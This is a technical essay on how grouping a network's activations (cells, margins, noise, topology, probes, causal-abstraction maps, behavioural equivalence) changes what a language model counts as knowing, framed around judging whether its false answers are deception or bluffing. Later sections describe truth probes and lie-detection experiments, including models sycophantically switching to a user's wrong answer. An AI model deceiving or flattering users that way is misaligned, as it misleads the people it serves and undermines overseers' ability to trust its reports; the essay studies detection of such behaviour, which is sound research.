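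Dutant's *Inexact Knowledge, Margin for Error and Positive Introspection* sets out Williamson's argument against positive introspection, which philosophers call the KK principle. Mr Magoo judges the height of a tree by eye and may be wrong by an inch. Whatever the tree's height, he does not know that it isn't 1 inch shorter, since he could easily have made the same judgement about the shorter tree. Magoo may know that this margin-for-error principle is true of him. Suppose the tree is 100 inches tall and he knows that it is not 0 inches tall. By the KK principle, he knows that he knows this. By the margin principle, he could not know it if the tree were 1 inch tall. He can therefore infer, and so know, that the tree is not 1 inch tall. If he repeats this reasoning 99 more times, he knows that the tree is not 100 inches tall, which is false. Williamson therefore gives up the KK principle.

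In the closeness model, the margin principle holds by construction, and the chain of inferences breaks when no Ks are left for the next step. At 111 the network knows that h is not 0. The statement "h is not 0" is true there with up to six Ks in front of it, but not with seven.

Williamson (2013) proves in *Very Improbable Knowing* that the KK principle fails in a model exactly when its indistinguishability relation is not transitive. Suppose x is indistinguishable from y and y from z, but not x from z, and let p be true at exactly the points that x cannot be distinguished from. The agent knows p at x. It does not know p at y, because z is a possibility there and p is false at z. Since the agent cannot rule out y at x, it knows p there without knowing that it knows. For the converse, suppose the agent knows p at x without knowing that it knows. Then there is some y that it cannot rule out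 at x, and some z, where p is false, that it cannot rule out at y. The agent can rule out z at x because it knows p there, so the relation is not transitive.

He also asks how low the probability that an agent knows something can be, given the possibilities it can't rule out, when it does know it. The probability can be arbitrarily close to 0. Suppose the run set contains one run on 010, 99 runs on 011 that differ only in the weather outside, and one run on 100, all equally probable. At 010 the network knows that a is 0, but it would not know this in 99 of the 100 runs it can't rule out there, so the probability that it knows is 1%.

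Several philosophers have tried to limit Williamson's argument for margins. Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, finds that it does not cover situations where the quantity in question has the same value in all close cases. Dokic and Égré, in *Margin for error and the transparency of knowledge*, think that Williamson conflates perceptual knowledge with other kinds. Cohen (2023), in *The Uncoordinated Teachers Puzzle*, holds that a margin describes what an agent learns from one inexact perception, not everything it knows. For a network, this would distinguish between what a single layer gets from one vector and what the whole network can work out.

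Williamson replies to a different worry, that KK may fail only because the models are very simple. His main example is an unmarked clock face seen from a distance. He argues that KK still fails in more detailed models, provided that they meet some general conditions, such as treating every position of the hand alike and making positions that are close together harder to tell apart than positions that are far apart.

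### What an agent perceives and what it reports

Halpern (2004), in *Intransitivity and Vagueness*, traces the problem to a different source. He imagines a robot that tastes coffee with a sensor that measures sugar in steps of 10 grains, so 0–9 grains give a reading of 0 and 10–19 grains a reading of 1. This groups the amounts into cells, and the robot can distinguish 9 grains from 10. He then supposes that the sensor can err, reading a cup as if it held up to 4 grains more or fewer. Two cups with the same amount of sugar can now give readings one apart, so the robot sensibly reports two cups as equally sweet whenever their readings differ by at most one.

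These reports are intransitive. The robot always reports cups that differ by one grain as equally sweet, and it always distinguishes cups that differ by 28 grains or more. (Halpern gives 18, but 6 grains can produce a reading of 1 and 24 grains a reading of 2, so the robot can report them as equally sweet.) Having the same reading is still an equivalence relation if it relates tastings, each with its own reading, rather than amounts of sugar.

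The same approach works for the network if a later stage reads h with an error of at most 1, a point consists of the input and the reading, and the view is the reading. At a reading of 2, h may be 1, 2 or 3, so the network knows that a is 0 and knows that it knows. At a reading of 3, h may be 4, so the network doesn't know a. All S5 properties hold, but the input alone no longer determines what the network knows. On 011, for example, the reading may be 2, 3 or 4, and the network knows a only if the reading is 2.

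Williamson's margin principle fails in this model. If h is 3 and the reading is 4, the possible values are 3, 4 and 5, so the network knows that h is not 2. The two accounts are still connected, because Halpern shows that an agent would report a fact on every possible reading exactly when the fact holds at every state within twice the largest error of the true state. In the example, 000 and 001 are the only inputs where the network knows that a is 0 whatever the reading, and they are also the inputs where it knows this under closeness with a limit of 2. Closeness can therefore be read as a claim about what the network knows whatever the noise.

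Dutant accepts much of this and adds an argument against the margin principle. Under closeness, the set of values that the network can't rule out differs at each of the eight inputs: {0, 1} at 000, {0, 1, 2} at 001, {1, 2, 3} at 010, and so on. Anyone told exactly what the network knows could therefore work out the input, although the network doesn't know it. On Halpern's account, the network's state of knowledge carries no more information than what the network knows.

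Dutant disagrees with Halpern about introspection. Halpern's model guarantees introspection only because it assumes the agent has perfect access to its own reading. If another part of the network measures that reading with its own error, each point needs a third component, and the KK principle may fail again. S5 holds here because the analyst stopped at two components.

### Noise and probability thresholds

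So far, an error of 1 has counted as much as no error. The analyst can instead assign probabilities to the errors and require only that a fact be probable enough, as in the definition of K^α. Suppose that all eight inputs are equally probable and that the reading is correct with probability 80%, one too high with 10% and one too low with 10%. At a reading of 3, h is 3 with probability 80% and 2 or 4 with probability 10% each. So a is 0 and b is 1 with probability 90% each, and c is 1 with probability 80%. The table shows what the network knows at two readings for different thresholds.

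| Threshold | Reading 2 | Reading 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | a, b, c | a, b, c |
| 90% | a, b | a, b |
| 95% | a | none |
| 100% | a | none |

At a 90% threshold, the network knows the same inputs as with the original pairs, and nobody has to draw a boundary. If the noise is stronger, with a 60% chance of a correct reading and 20% for each error, then given a reading of 3, the probability that a is 0 is only 80%, and the network knows none of the three inputs at that threshold. The result also changes if some inputs are more common than others.

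Introspection holds because the probabilities depend only on the reading, which the network has. Two other S5 properties fail. The truth property fails when h is 4 and the reading is 3, because the network then counts as knowing that a is 0 under the 90% threshold, although a is 1. An examiner using this notion of knowledge would have to check separately that an assertion was false, or the network's true display "a is 1" would count as deception. Distribution fails at a reading of 3, because "h is not 2" and "h is not 4" each have a probability of 90%, but both hold with a probability of only 80%. The network therefore knows each statement but not their conjunction.

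It is hard to say what should set the amount of noise. Halpern's sensor has an error that an engineer could measure, and he gives ordinary causes for it, such as a faulty sensor or a sense of taste dulled by three sweet cups. In an ordinary network, the next layer receives the activations without such noise, apart from rounding differences that come from a busy server. An operator could measure these by sending the same prompt many times, but they are probably much too small to hide the facts that an analyst wants to hide, which leaves K close to the exact view. The analyst would have to add any noise large enough to matter.

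The amount of noise is also easy to misjudge in a space with many dimensions. Suppose that each of the 4,096 entries receives independent normal noise with standard deviation σ, and that an observer has to say which of two equally probable prompts produced the noisy vector. If the original vectors are a distance m apart, the best guess is wrong with probability Φ(−m/2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The closest pair of final vectors that Nikolaou and colleagues found in Llama was 0.620 apart. For that pair, the guess is wrong 5% of the time when σ is about 0.19. The noise vector then has a length of about 12, almost twenty times the distance between the original vectors, but the error rate is still low because only the noise along the line between them affects the guess.

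### Facts that some finite precision settles

To group activations by cells, closeness or noise, we have to choose a boundary, a distance or a noise level. Topology, the part of mathematics that studies nearness without fixing distances, offers a way to avoid choosing any of these numbers. Lawrence Moss and Rohit Parikh presented a logic of this kind in 1992. *Topological Reasoning and The Logic of Knowledge*, by Dabrowski, Moss and Parikh, gives the full version and uses the example of a policeman who measures the speed of passing cars. His knowledge of a car's speed depends on his instrument, and he can learn more by using a better one.

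A situation in this logic pairs the actual state with the set of states that the measurement so far leaves open. K p holds if p is true throughout that set. Another operator, applied to a statement, means that some additional effort, which shrinks the set around the actual state, would make the statement true. Suppose h is 3 and the measurement leaves 2, 3 and 4 open. The network doesn't know a, but it would if a finer measurement left only 2 and 3. In this logic K keeps the S5 properties.

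*Knowability as Continuity* (Baltag and van Benthem, 2025) builds on this tradition and defines when a fact is knowable. Applied to activations, p is knowable at a point if, for some distance ε > 0, p holds at every point in the run set whose activations lie within ε of that point's activations. ε may differ from point to point. For example, if the speed limit is 50 and a car is doing 50.2, an instrument accurate to 0.1 can establish that it is speeding. At 49.8, it is knowable that the car is not speeding. At exactly 50, this is not knowable, because any instrument with a nonzero margin of error leaves open some speed above the limit.

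Doubling all the activations doubles ε, so whether p is knowable does not depend on the units. Positive introspection holds, because if every point within ε of the actual one satisfies p, then p is knowable at all of those points. Negative introspection fails. At exactly 50 it is not knowable that the car is within the limit, but it is knowable at values just below 50, such as 49.999, so no finite precision is enough to show at 50 that this is unknowable. The resulting logic is S4, which is S5 without negative introspection.

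The definition adds almost nothing for a language model. With a finite number of prompts, there is a smallest distance between different vectors, and any ε below it leaves only the actual vector. So every fact known under K on the exact view is also knowable. In the small network, any ε below 1 is small enough. Baltag and van Benthem note that their notion becomes the ordinary S5 one in discrete spaces, where each point has a neighbourhood containing no other point. They also define a stronger notion for an observer who must know in advance how precise the measurement has to be, but on a finite set any ε below the smallest distance is precise enough at every point.

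Related definitions collapse in the same way. *Logic and Topology for Knowledge, Knowability, and Belief* (2016) treats a proposition as believed, roughly, when it is true in all possible alternatives except a "nowhere dense" set, which is a topologically negligible one. In a discrete space only the empty set is nowhere dense, so a believed proposition must be true in every alternative.

The topological account is more useful for a network whose inputs are real numbers, such as temperatures. If a, b and c may take any value between 0 and 1, the input (1, 0, 0) gives h = 4 and the output 1, but the slightest decrease in a changes the output to 0. So it is not knowable at (1, 0, 0) that the output is 1, but it is knowable at (1, 0, 1), where h = 5. The account also treats the effort of measuring as separate from the network. An examiner can measure activations more and more precisely, but the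 later layers use them only once, at the hardware's precision.

### Which verdicts survive a change of model

Analysts often work with a grouped model because the full one is too large, and then need to know which results carry over. In model checking, replacing a detailed model with a smaller one is called abstraction. *Verification of agent knowledge in dynamic access control policies* (2014) uses a class of formulas called ACTLK, built from ground facts and their negations using "and", "or", K and operators about all possible futures, such as "at the next step, whatever happens". These formulas cannot have a negation in front of K. If an ACTLK formula holds in the abstract model, it also holds in the detailed one.

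To build the abstract model, the analyst merges points into abstract states, combining only points that agree on the ground facts in use, and keeps every connection. If the network could not distinguish x from y in the detailed model, it cannot distinguish their abstract states, and if y could follow x, the abstract state of y can follow that of x. As in the proof of the law about finer views, it follows that if K p holds at the abstract state of x, it also holds at x. The same argument works for the future operators, so the law extends to models with fewer points and to statements about time.

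If an analyst verifies "At every future moment, either the assistant does not state a closing time or it knows the closing time" in the abstract model, the formula also holds in the detailed one. The same is not true of "The network does not know c", which can hold in the abstract model and fail in the detailed one. *Generalized Strong Preservation by Abstract Interpretation* calls the one-way guarantee from the abstract model to the detailed one weak preservation. Under strong preservation, the two models agree on every formula of the language.

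Whether a grouping achieves strong preservation depends on the facts in the vocabulary. The two inputs in each original pair have the same values of a and b. If formulas mention only a, b and K, each formula has the same truth value at a point of the eight-point exact model and at the corresponding point of the four-point merged model, even when K is under a negation. This is because the network knows a and b everywhere in both models, so K adds no distinctions beyond those a and b already make. The shifted pairs can't serve as abstract states for these formulas, because one of them groups 011 with 100, which have different values of a.

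Existing tools cover knowledge only in part. *Practical Abstraction for Model Checking of Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) checks whether a coercer learns how a voter voted, but it records what the coercer knows in an ordinary variable instead of using K. *Practical Model Reductions for Verification of Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) presents a tool that removes chosen variables while preserving formulas about all futures, and leaves the extension to knowledge for later work.

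Cells, closeness and chaining all give a coarser view than the exact one, so if a deception test finds deception under any of them, that finding also holds on the exact view, but a finding of bluffing may not. Probability thresholds give no guarantee in either direction. For example, at a reading of 3, the 90% threshold counts the network as knowing that a is 0, but a finer view that included h itself might show that h is 4 and a is 1.

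## What have experiments shown about verdicts that depend on the grouping?

Researchers group activations into classes for many purposes, such as measuring how much a layer retains about its input or training a probe to recognise true statements. Their results show how much a verdict about knowledge can change with the grouping.

### Cells and the information bottleneck

The information bottleneck is a theory of why trained networks work on inputs that were not in their training data. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) explains that, according to this theory, training removes irrelevant detail about the input from the activations and keeps what matters for the task. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tested the theory in 2017 by following a small network through training, and reported a fitting phase followed by a long compression phase in which the hidden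 layers lost information about the input. If that is right, a network comes to know less about its input as it learns its task.

They measured the loss with mutual information. For an input X and a layer's activations T, this is the average number of bits that someone who learns T gains about X:

I(X; T) = H(T) − H(T | X)

Here H(T) is the entropy of T, which measures how unpredictable T is, and H(T | X) measures how unpredictable T remains once X is known. If the network computes T from X without randomness, H(T | X) is zero and I(X; T) equals H(T). If X also has n equally probable values and each leads to different activations, H(T) is log₂ n whatever the weights are, so training cannot change it.

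If X can be any real number in a range, the mutual information is infinite. For example, suppose X is a random number between 0 and 1 and T equals X. Learning T to three decimal places gives about 10 bits, learning it to six places gives about 20, and there is no limit to the number of places. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) attributes this to the ability of a deterministic network to encode its input in arbitrarily fine differences between activations.

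Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby found that the information changed during training because they divided the activations into cells and measured the information in the cell. To see this effect in the three-input network, suppose that all eight inputs are equally probable, and that training leaves the weight on a at 4 but reduces the weights on b and c from 2 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.05, because b and c are useless for the task. Before training, the hidden values are the integers from 0 to 7. After training, they are 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15 for the inputs with a = 0, and 4, 4.05, 4.1 and 4.15 for the inputs with a = 1.

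| Width of the cells | Information before training | Information after training | Inputs known after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 bits | 1 bit | a |
| 0.1 | 3 bits | 2 bits | a, b |
| 0.01 | 3 bits | 3 bits | a, b, c |
| exact values | 3 bits | 3 bits | a, b, c |

With wide cells, training makes the network lose its knowledge of b and c. With narrow cells it loses nothing.

Andrew Saxe and colleagues objected in 2018 that the reported compression depended on the activation function. The original experiments used tanh, which maps large positive numbers to just below 1 and large negative numbers to just above −1. As the weights grow, more activations end up in the two outermost cells. According to *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Saxe's group also built a network without a function that squeezes large values together this way, and it generalized well but showed no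 compression.

*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) repeated the original measurement with cells of different sizes. The network had 4,096 equally probable inputs, so the true mutual information between the input and each layer was 12 bits throughout. As the cells shrank, the curves for all layers approached 12 bits and the compression disappeared. The fall in the earlier curves was an estimation error.

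The error still followed a pattern, and Goldfeld and colleagues looked for its source. They added random noise to every hidden activation, both during and after training, which makes the mutual information finite and sensitive to the weights. Their simplest example is a single neuron with noise of standard deviation 0.01 and four possible inputs, of which −3, −1 and 1 belong to one category and 3 to the other. The neuron computes tanh(wx + u) for an input x. With w = 0.5 and u = 0, the results are −0.91, −0.46, 0.46 and 0.91, which are too far apart for the noise to blur, so the output carries 2 bits. With w = 5 and u = −10, the first three results lie within 0.0001 of −1, so the noise hides the differences between them. The output then carries about 0.8 bits, enough to identify only the category.

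In larger networks, too, the information fell when activations for inputs of the same category moved closer together. Measurements that grouped activations into cells tracked the same clustering in networks without noise. The original experiments had therefore detected a real change in the distances between activations, but no loss of information. Goldfeld and colleagues also found evidence that compression may not be what makes a network generalize.

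Their work bears on how much noise an analyst should assume. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits with different amounts of noise. The networks made an average of 50 errors without noise, 50 with a standard deviation of 0.05, 51 at 0.1, 86 at 0.2 and about 2,200 at 0.5. An analyst could set the noise at the highest level that does no harm, but this gives a range of permissible levels rather than a single one. This method also describes a network trained with noise, which may group its inputs differently from one trained without it.

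Another way to avoid choosing cells is to study a network whose activations have only a few possible values. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, trained such quantized networks and calculated the mutual information exactly. In every experiment, the output layer showed compression, meaning it lost knowledge of the inputs, but hidden layers did so only with some activation functions. The study also confirmed that, in ordinary networks, results can support or contradict the theory depending on how the cells are chosen. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) still described the source of the compression phase as debated.

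### A probe as a grouping

A probe assigns each activation vector a read-out, such as "true" or "false". If the analyst takes the read-out as the view, all activations with the same read-out form one class. K then keeps its S5 properties, as it does with cells. Unlike closeness, this grouping can put two distant vectors in the same class and two nearby ones in different classes.

A linear probe compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. On the single hidden value h of the three-input network, this amounts to comparing h with a number. A threshold of 4 gives a without error, but no threshold gives b, which is 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 as h goes from 0 to 7. The best choice is to answer "b is 1" when h is at least 2, which is right for six of the eight inputs. If this read-out is the view, the network knows that b is 0 at h = 0 and h = 1. It doesn't know b at the other six inputs,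 because the read-out is "1" at all of them and b is 0 at two of them. A single exception makes K false throughout its class, so K may be false everywhere even for a probe that is right 99% of the time. Researchers who report a probe's accuracy are therefore using a standard closer to a probability threshold.

A more powerful probe can read b by testing whether h is 2, 3, 6 or 7. If no two prompts in the run set lead to the same activations, as Nikolaou and colleagues proved for almost all weights, then for any fact p that the prompt determines, some probe can read off p. Because each prompt has its own activations, the probe can answer "yes" on those of prompts for which p is true and "no" on the others. On the view that this probe defines, the network knows at every point whether p is true.

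The construction works equally well for a network with random weights and for any p, including whether the number of letters in the prompt is prime or whether the prompt comes from a test. If the rest of the world is the same in every run, even the truth of "Lyon is the capital of France" counts as something that the prompt determines. The probe then contains the geographical facts, and the activations serve only to look up the right one.

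### Control tasks, usable information and linear probes

John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to measure how much a probe contributes by itself. Suppose a probe predicts from a word's activations whether the word is a noun or a verb. For the control task, the researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The network can't have learned them, so any success comes from the probe's capacity to memorize. Hewitt and Liang define the probe's selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

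For the three-input network, a control task would randomly label each of the eight inputs 0 or 1, giving 256 possible labelings. A probe that can tell all eight values of h apart can reproduce all 256, so its success in reading a is no evidence about the network. A threshold can reproduce only 16 (if either side may stand for 1), so its success is some evidence. But selectivity comes in degrees, and the analyst must still decide how much is enough. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) note in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that research on probes never settled how to weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity.

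Yilun Xu and colleagues proposed in 2020 to build the limit into the definition of information. The analyst chooses a family V of predictors, such as all linear ones. The usable information that T gives about p is

I_V(T → p) = H_V(p) − H_V(p | T)

where H_V(p) is the lowest average prediction error, in bits, of any predictor in V that does not see T, and H_V(p | T) is the lowest for predictors that do. If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. The table applies the definition to the three-input network, with V consisting of predictors that compare one number with a threshold and then state a probability. The last column replaces h by h − 4a, a number that a later layer could easily compute by subtracting 4 whenever the output is 1.

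| Fact | Information in h, without limits | Usable information in h | Usable information in h − 4a |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| b = 1 | 1 bit | 0.31 bits | 1 bit |
| c = 1 | 1 bit | 0.14 bits | 0.31 bits |

The subtraction makes b easier to read, although it removes a and adds no information. The new number is a coarser view than h but gives more usable information about b. So a finer view can give less usable information about a ground fact, even though it never removes knowledge of one. This is a strength for anyone who wants to credit the network's layers with making facts available, but it also means that the examiner cannot infer from a failure at one layer that the fact is out of reach at the next. The analyst also now has to choose the family V instead of the cells.

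Most researchers choose linear probes, relying on the linear representation hypothesis that networks encode features as directions in the space of activations. Sutter and colleagues list exceptions, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. Linearity also restricts a probe little when the vectors have many entries. A linear probe on vectors with d entries can reproduce any labelling of d + 1 prompts, unless their vectors lie in a flat subspace of lower dimension. With 4,096 entries, it can therefore fit random labels on as many as 4,097 prompts. The more useful measure is its accuracy on prompts outside its training data, which depends on how much they differ from the training prompts.

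### Aligning any algorithm with any network

Some researchers hoped to get past these difficulties by changing activations as well as reading them. Their method, causal abstraction, tests whether a network carries out a given algorithm, meaning a set of variables computed in order from the input to the answer. An alignment map reversibly recodes a layer's activations into new numbers and assigns some of these numbers to each variable. To test the map, the researcher runs the network on one input, replaces the numbers for one variable with those from another input, converts the result back into activations and lets the network finish. If the algorithm is the right one, the network's answer should match the algorithm's answer after the same replacement. The score is the share of replacements for which the two answers agree. An alignment map is thus a set of groupings, one for each variable,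 with the added requirement that the network behave as the algorithm predicts when those numbers are replaced.

Sutter and colleagues proved that this requirement excludes almost nothing if the map can be any reversible function. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No layer gives two inputs the same activations.
- At every layer, and for every possible answer, some activations lead to that answer.
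- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Any algorithm for the task then aligns perfectly with any such network.

To see how the proof works, suppose the three-input network has a second hidden number k, which is always 0 and does not affect the output. The network's output equals a. A roundabout algorithm also always outputs a. It first computes v, which is true if a equals b and false otherwise, and then outputs b if v is true and the opposite of b if v is false. On the input 110, v is true. If we replace v with its value on 100, which is false, the algorithm outputs 0, although a is 1 on both inputs.

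To make the network do the same, the map recodes each pair (h, k) as two numbers, both equal to h. One stands for v, and the other is spare. Taking the first number from 100 and the second from 110 gives (4, 6), a combination that no input produces. The map can therefore convert it back into any unused activations, including a pair with h below 4, which makes the network output 0. There are 56 mixed combinations and infinitely many unused activations, so the same method works for every other replacement and for any other algorithm. The map carries out the algorithm itself, and the network only has to have different activations for different inputs and a way to produce each answer.

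In practice a map has to be learned from examples, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether this happens. In one task, a small network takes four vectors and outputs whether the statements "the first equals the second" and "the third equals the fourth" are both true or both false. They compared linear maps with non-linear ones built from reversible neural networks. With linear maps, the score for the algorithm that computes both equalities fell sharply in the third layer, which would suggest that the network no longer represents them separately there. With non-linear maps, the score was close to perfect in every layer. The most complex maps also scored over 80% on networks with random weights, where guessing gives 50%.

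A further experiment used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million weights. A typical prompt was "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should be continued with "Juana". The algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. Only the two larger models learned the task. With non-linear maps, the algorithm still aligned with models of every size, and it aligned perfectly with all of them when their weights were random. The largest model began to master the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer non-linear map scored almost perfectly at every stage of its training. Linear maps scored almost perfectly only when the model was fully trained.

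The most telling test involved networks whose algorithm was known, because the researchers had trained them to use it. The task was to say whether, among three pairs of vectors, the first and second pairs both match or the second and third both match. One algorithm checks each of these two combinations and accepts either ("and-or-and"). The other checks whether the second pair matches and whether at least one of the others does ("and-or"). These are the scores at the layer where the training had placed the variables:

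| Algorithm the network was trained to use | Algorithm tested | Score with simple maps | Score with non-linear maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| and-or-and | and-or-and | perfect | almost perfect |
| and-or-and | and-or | about 0.75 | almost perfect |
| and-or | and-or | perfect | perfect |
| and-or | and-or-and | about 0.65 | perfect |

Using a linear map or no map identified the right algorithm in both cases, but non-linear maps could not distinguish the two.

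Sutter and colleagues point out that their theorem proves only that a perfect map exists, which they compare to extreme overfitting. It does not prove that anyone can learn the map from limited data or that the map will work on new inputs. They also note that the theorem's assumption that every answer is reachable from every layer can fail in language models. One algorithm, which copies the first vector, never scored above about 50% with any map, probably because the maps were too small, since a map trained on only 1,000 examples fitted them almost perfectly. When the test prompts contained names absent from the map's training data, the alignment with the random Pythia model failed, while the trained model still scored perfectly with a non-linear map and fairly well with a linear one.

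The score on new names therefore distinguished a trained model from a random one, while the score on familiar names did not. The researchers still do not conclude that linear maps are correct. They find it suggestive that the linear score rises as the model learns the task, but say that they cannot turn this intuition into an argument. A linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it too may have learned part of the task. They advise deciding case by case.

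### Truth probes on new kinds of statement

The most important probes for testing deception are those that use a model's activations to predict whether a statement is true. Early ones did well on the kind of statement in their training data. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann then tested such probes on negated statements. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that the probes failed even on negations of sentences from their training data. Levinstein and Herrmann took this as a reason to doubt that the probes had found anything like belief.

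If every statement in the run set has the form "Paris is the capital of France" or "Lyon is the capital of France", then "the statement is true" and "the city and the country belong together" are true at exactly the same points, so the network knows one whenever it knows the other. Adding "Lyon is not the capital of France" separates them, because that statement is true but its city and country do not belong together. If a probe's read-out follows the pairing, the class with the read-out "true" now contains both true affirmative statements and false negated ones, so under this grouping the network no longer knows whether any given statement is true.

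*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports a result of this form. Probes trained on simple positive statements separated true from false almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the same probes had an AUC close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, so they nearly always ranked false statements above true ones. If the view also included whether the statement contains "not", an analyst could reverse the read-out for negated statements and recover the truth. In the middle layers, the probes worked on both kinds of statement without this information.

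Whether a probe generalizes to negations also depends on the model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trained probes on positive statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B and succeeded on all six for the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, whichever of several simple probe designs the researchers used. So Levinstein and Herrmann's objection holds for the models and layers they examined, but the failure on negation is not a general feature of language models.

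Other prompt changes still cause probes to fail on large models. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with five kinds of truth (definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction and ethical judgements). A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. They then tested the probes on sycophantic answers. They asked the model a science question, asked it again with the user's preferred answer and a note such as "I have a PhD in Mathematics from Berkeley", and counted a switch to the preferred answer as a lie. The five probes scored about 0.55 on this test, barely better than guessing.

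The experiment counts a model as lying if it changes its answer when an expert disagrees, but the model may have been persuaded. In K on the exact view, the model knew the right answer whether it lied or was persuaded, because the question determines the answer. The probes may therefore have failed because they missed lies or because some of the switches were not lies.

A second set used the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world", and counted true statements as lies because the user expected false ones. The probes again scored about 0.55. On these labels, a probe that followed the literal truth would have scored close to 0, and one that followed the user's expectations close to 1.

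Ying and colleagues then trained a single probe on all the sets together, and it performed well on every one. They conclude that a general direction for truthfulness exists and that probes trained on one set fail to find it. They also found directions that work for only one kind of truth. To predict when a probe will transfer, they compared the weights w_A and w_B of two probes by

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_A·Σw_B ÷ √((w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B))

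where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test set. This number accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary angle between the weights. The formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test set. The result therefore says that a probe works on new prompts insofar as it scores them like a probe trained on those prompts, which is close to what one would expect. It is useful mainly because it shows that the angle alone is misleading: the activations vary along fewer than 100 of 8,192 directions, and differences between probes in the remaining directions hardly matter.

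Probes fail on sycophancy partly because of the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Probes trained on four kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the raw versions of two Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the assistant versions. So probes of the same design group these answers differently before and after that training.

The success of a jointly trained probe leaves open whether the activations separate true from false statements on unfamiliar prompts, or whether each new kind of prompt needs its own labels. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* trains and tests probes on the same increasingly unusual prompts, so a failure cannot come from transfer between kinds of prompt. It reports that the separation weakens as the statements look less like the model's training text. A probe fitted to unusual prompts may therefore fail because no linear grouping of the activations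 fully separates true statements from false ones.

### Which verdicts survived

The table collects the verdicts for which an experiment changed the grouping and compared the results.

| Verdict | Change of grouping | Did it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers lose information about the input during training | smaller cells | no |
| Output layers lose such information | exact states of quantized networks | yes, in every experiment |
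| The network uses one algorithm and not another | from linear to non-linear maps | no |
| Only the trained Pythia model tracks who gives and who receives, when the names are new | from linear to non-linear maps | yes |
| The model separates true from false simple statements | probes trained on another of the five kinds of truth | yes, in Llama-3.3-70B |
| The model does not register its sycophantic answers | from probes trained on one kind of truth to a probe trained on all sets | no |

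The last row matters to an examiner because the verdict can depend on the probe's training data. Suppose the assistant agrees with a customer's wrong answer, and the examiner uses a probe to judge what the assistant knew, with a probability threshold instead of certainty. A probe trained on factual statements will often give no sign that the model registered the falsehood, so the answer will count as a bluff. The probe trained on all the sets will usually give such a sign from the same activations, so the same answer will count as deception.

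## Can the network's own behaviour decide the grouping?

If the network itself determined the grouping, two examiners could not reach opposite conclusions about what it knows just because they trained their probes on different data. One proposal is to count two internal states as the same when they lead to the same outputs, or the same output probabilities, whatever input comes next. Computer scientists call these states behaviourally equivalent.

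The three-input network takes no further input, so only its output matters. A yes-or-no output gives two classes (h from 0 to 3, and h from 4 to 7), so the network again knows only a. If the output is h itself, there are eight classes, as on the exact view.

Behaviour over time can separate more states than a single output can. Suppose the network now runs in a loop. At each step it outputs 1 if h is at least 4 and 0 otherwise, then adds 2 to h, replacing 8 with 0 and 9 with 1.

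| h at the start | Outputs, repeating every four steps |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| 2 or 3 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| 4 or 5 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| 6 or 7 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |

The first two outputs separate all four rows, and longer sequences separate nothing more. The classes are the same pairs that were chosen arbitrarily as cells earlier, but now the outputs give a reason for choosing them. The shifted cells put 3 and 4 together, even though 3 and 4 have different first outputs. With the behavioural grouping, the network knows a and b at the start of the loop but never c. Having the same outputs is an equivalence relation, so K keeps all its S5 properties.

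### Automata

The idea is old in automata theory. A deterministic finite automaton has finitely many states, moves from one to another with each token it reads, and accepts or rejects the sequence so far according to its state. Two sequences are equivalent if the automaton accepts exactly the same continuations after both. In the late 1950s John Myhill and Anil Nerode showed that the smallest automaton with the same behaviour has as many states as there are equivalence classes. This automaton is unique, apart from the names of its states.

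Moses remarks that for a finite-state machine it is often natural to take the machine's state as its local state. Behavioural equivalence goes further and merges states when the difference between them never affects what the machine does. The recurrent network that records the latest token and whether the number of red tokens is odd has six states. If its only output is whether that number is odd, the six states reduce to two. Under this grouping, after "red, green, blue" the network still knows that a red token has come, but not that the latest token was blue.

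For machines that can make hidden choices, computer scientists often use a stricter relation, bisimulation. Two states are bisimilar if they give the same output and each possible step from either one has a matching step from the other that leads to a bisimilar state. For example, two drinks machines might each take two button presses, with one making a hidden choice between tea and coffee at the first press and the other at the second. They can produce the same drinks but are not bisimilar, because after one press only the second machine can still produce either drink. In a deterministic machine, states are bisimilar exactly when they give the same outputs under every continuation. The stricter relation hardly matters for a language model, because its random choices appear in its text.

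### Causal states

Language models output probabilities, so they need a version of the idea that includes them. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, supplied the theory for any process that emits a sequence of symbols. Two histories s and s′ are equivalent if and only if

P(future | s) = P(future | s′) for every possible future.

The classes are the process's causal states. Physicists still use this definition. For example, *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) applies it to chains of magnetic spins.

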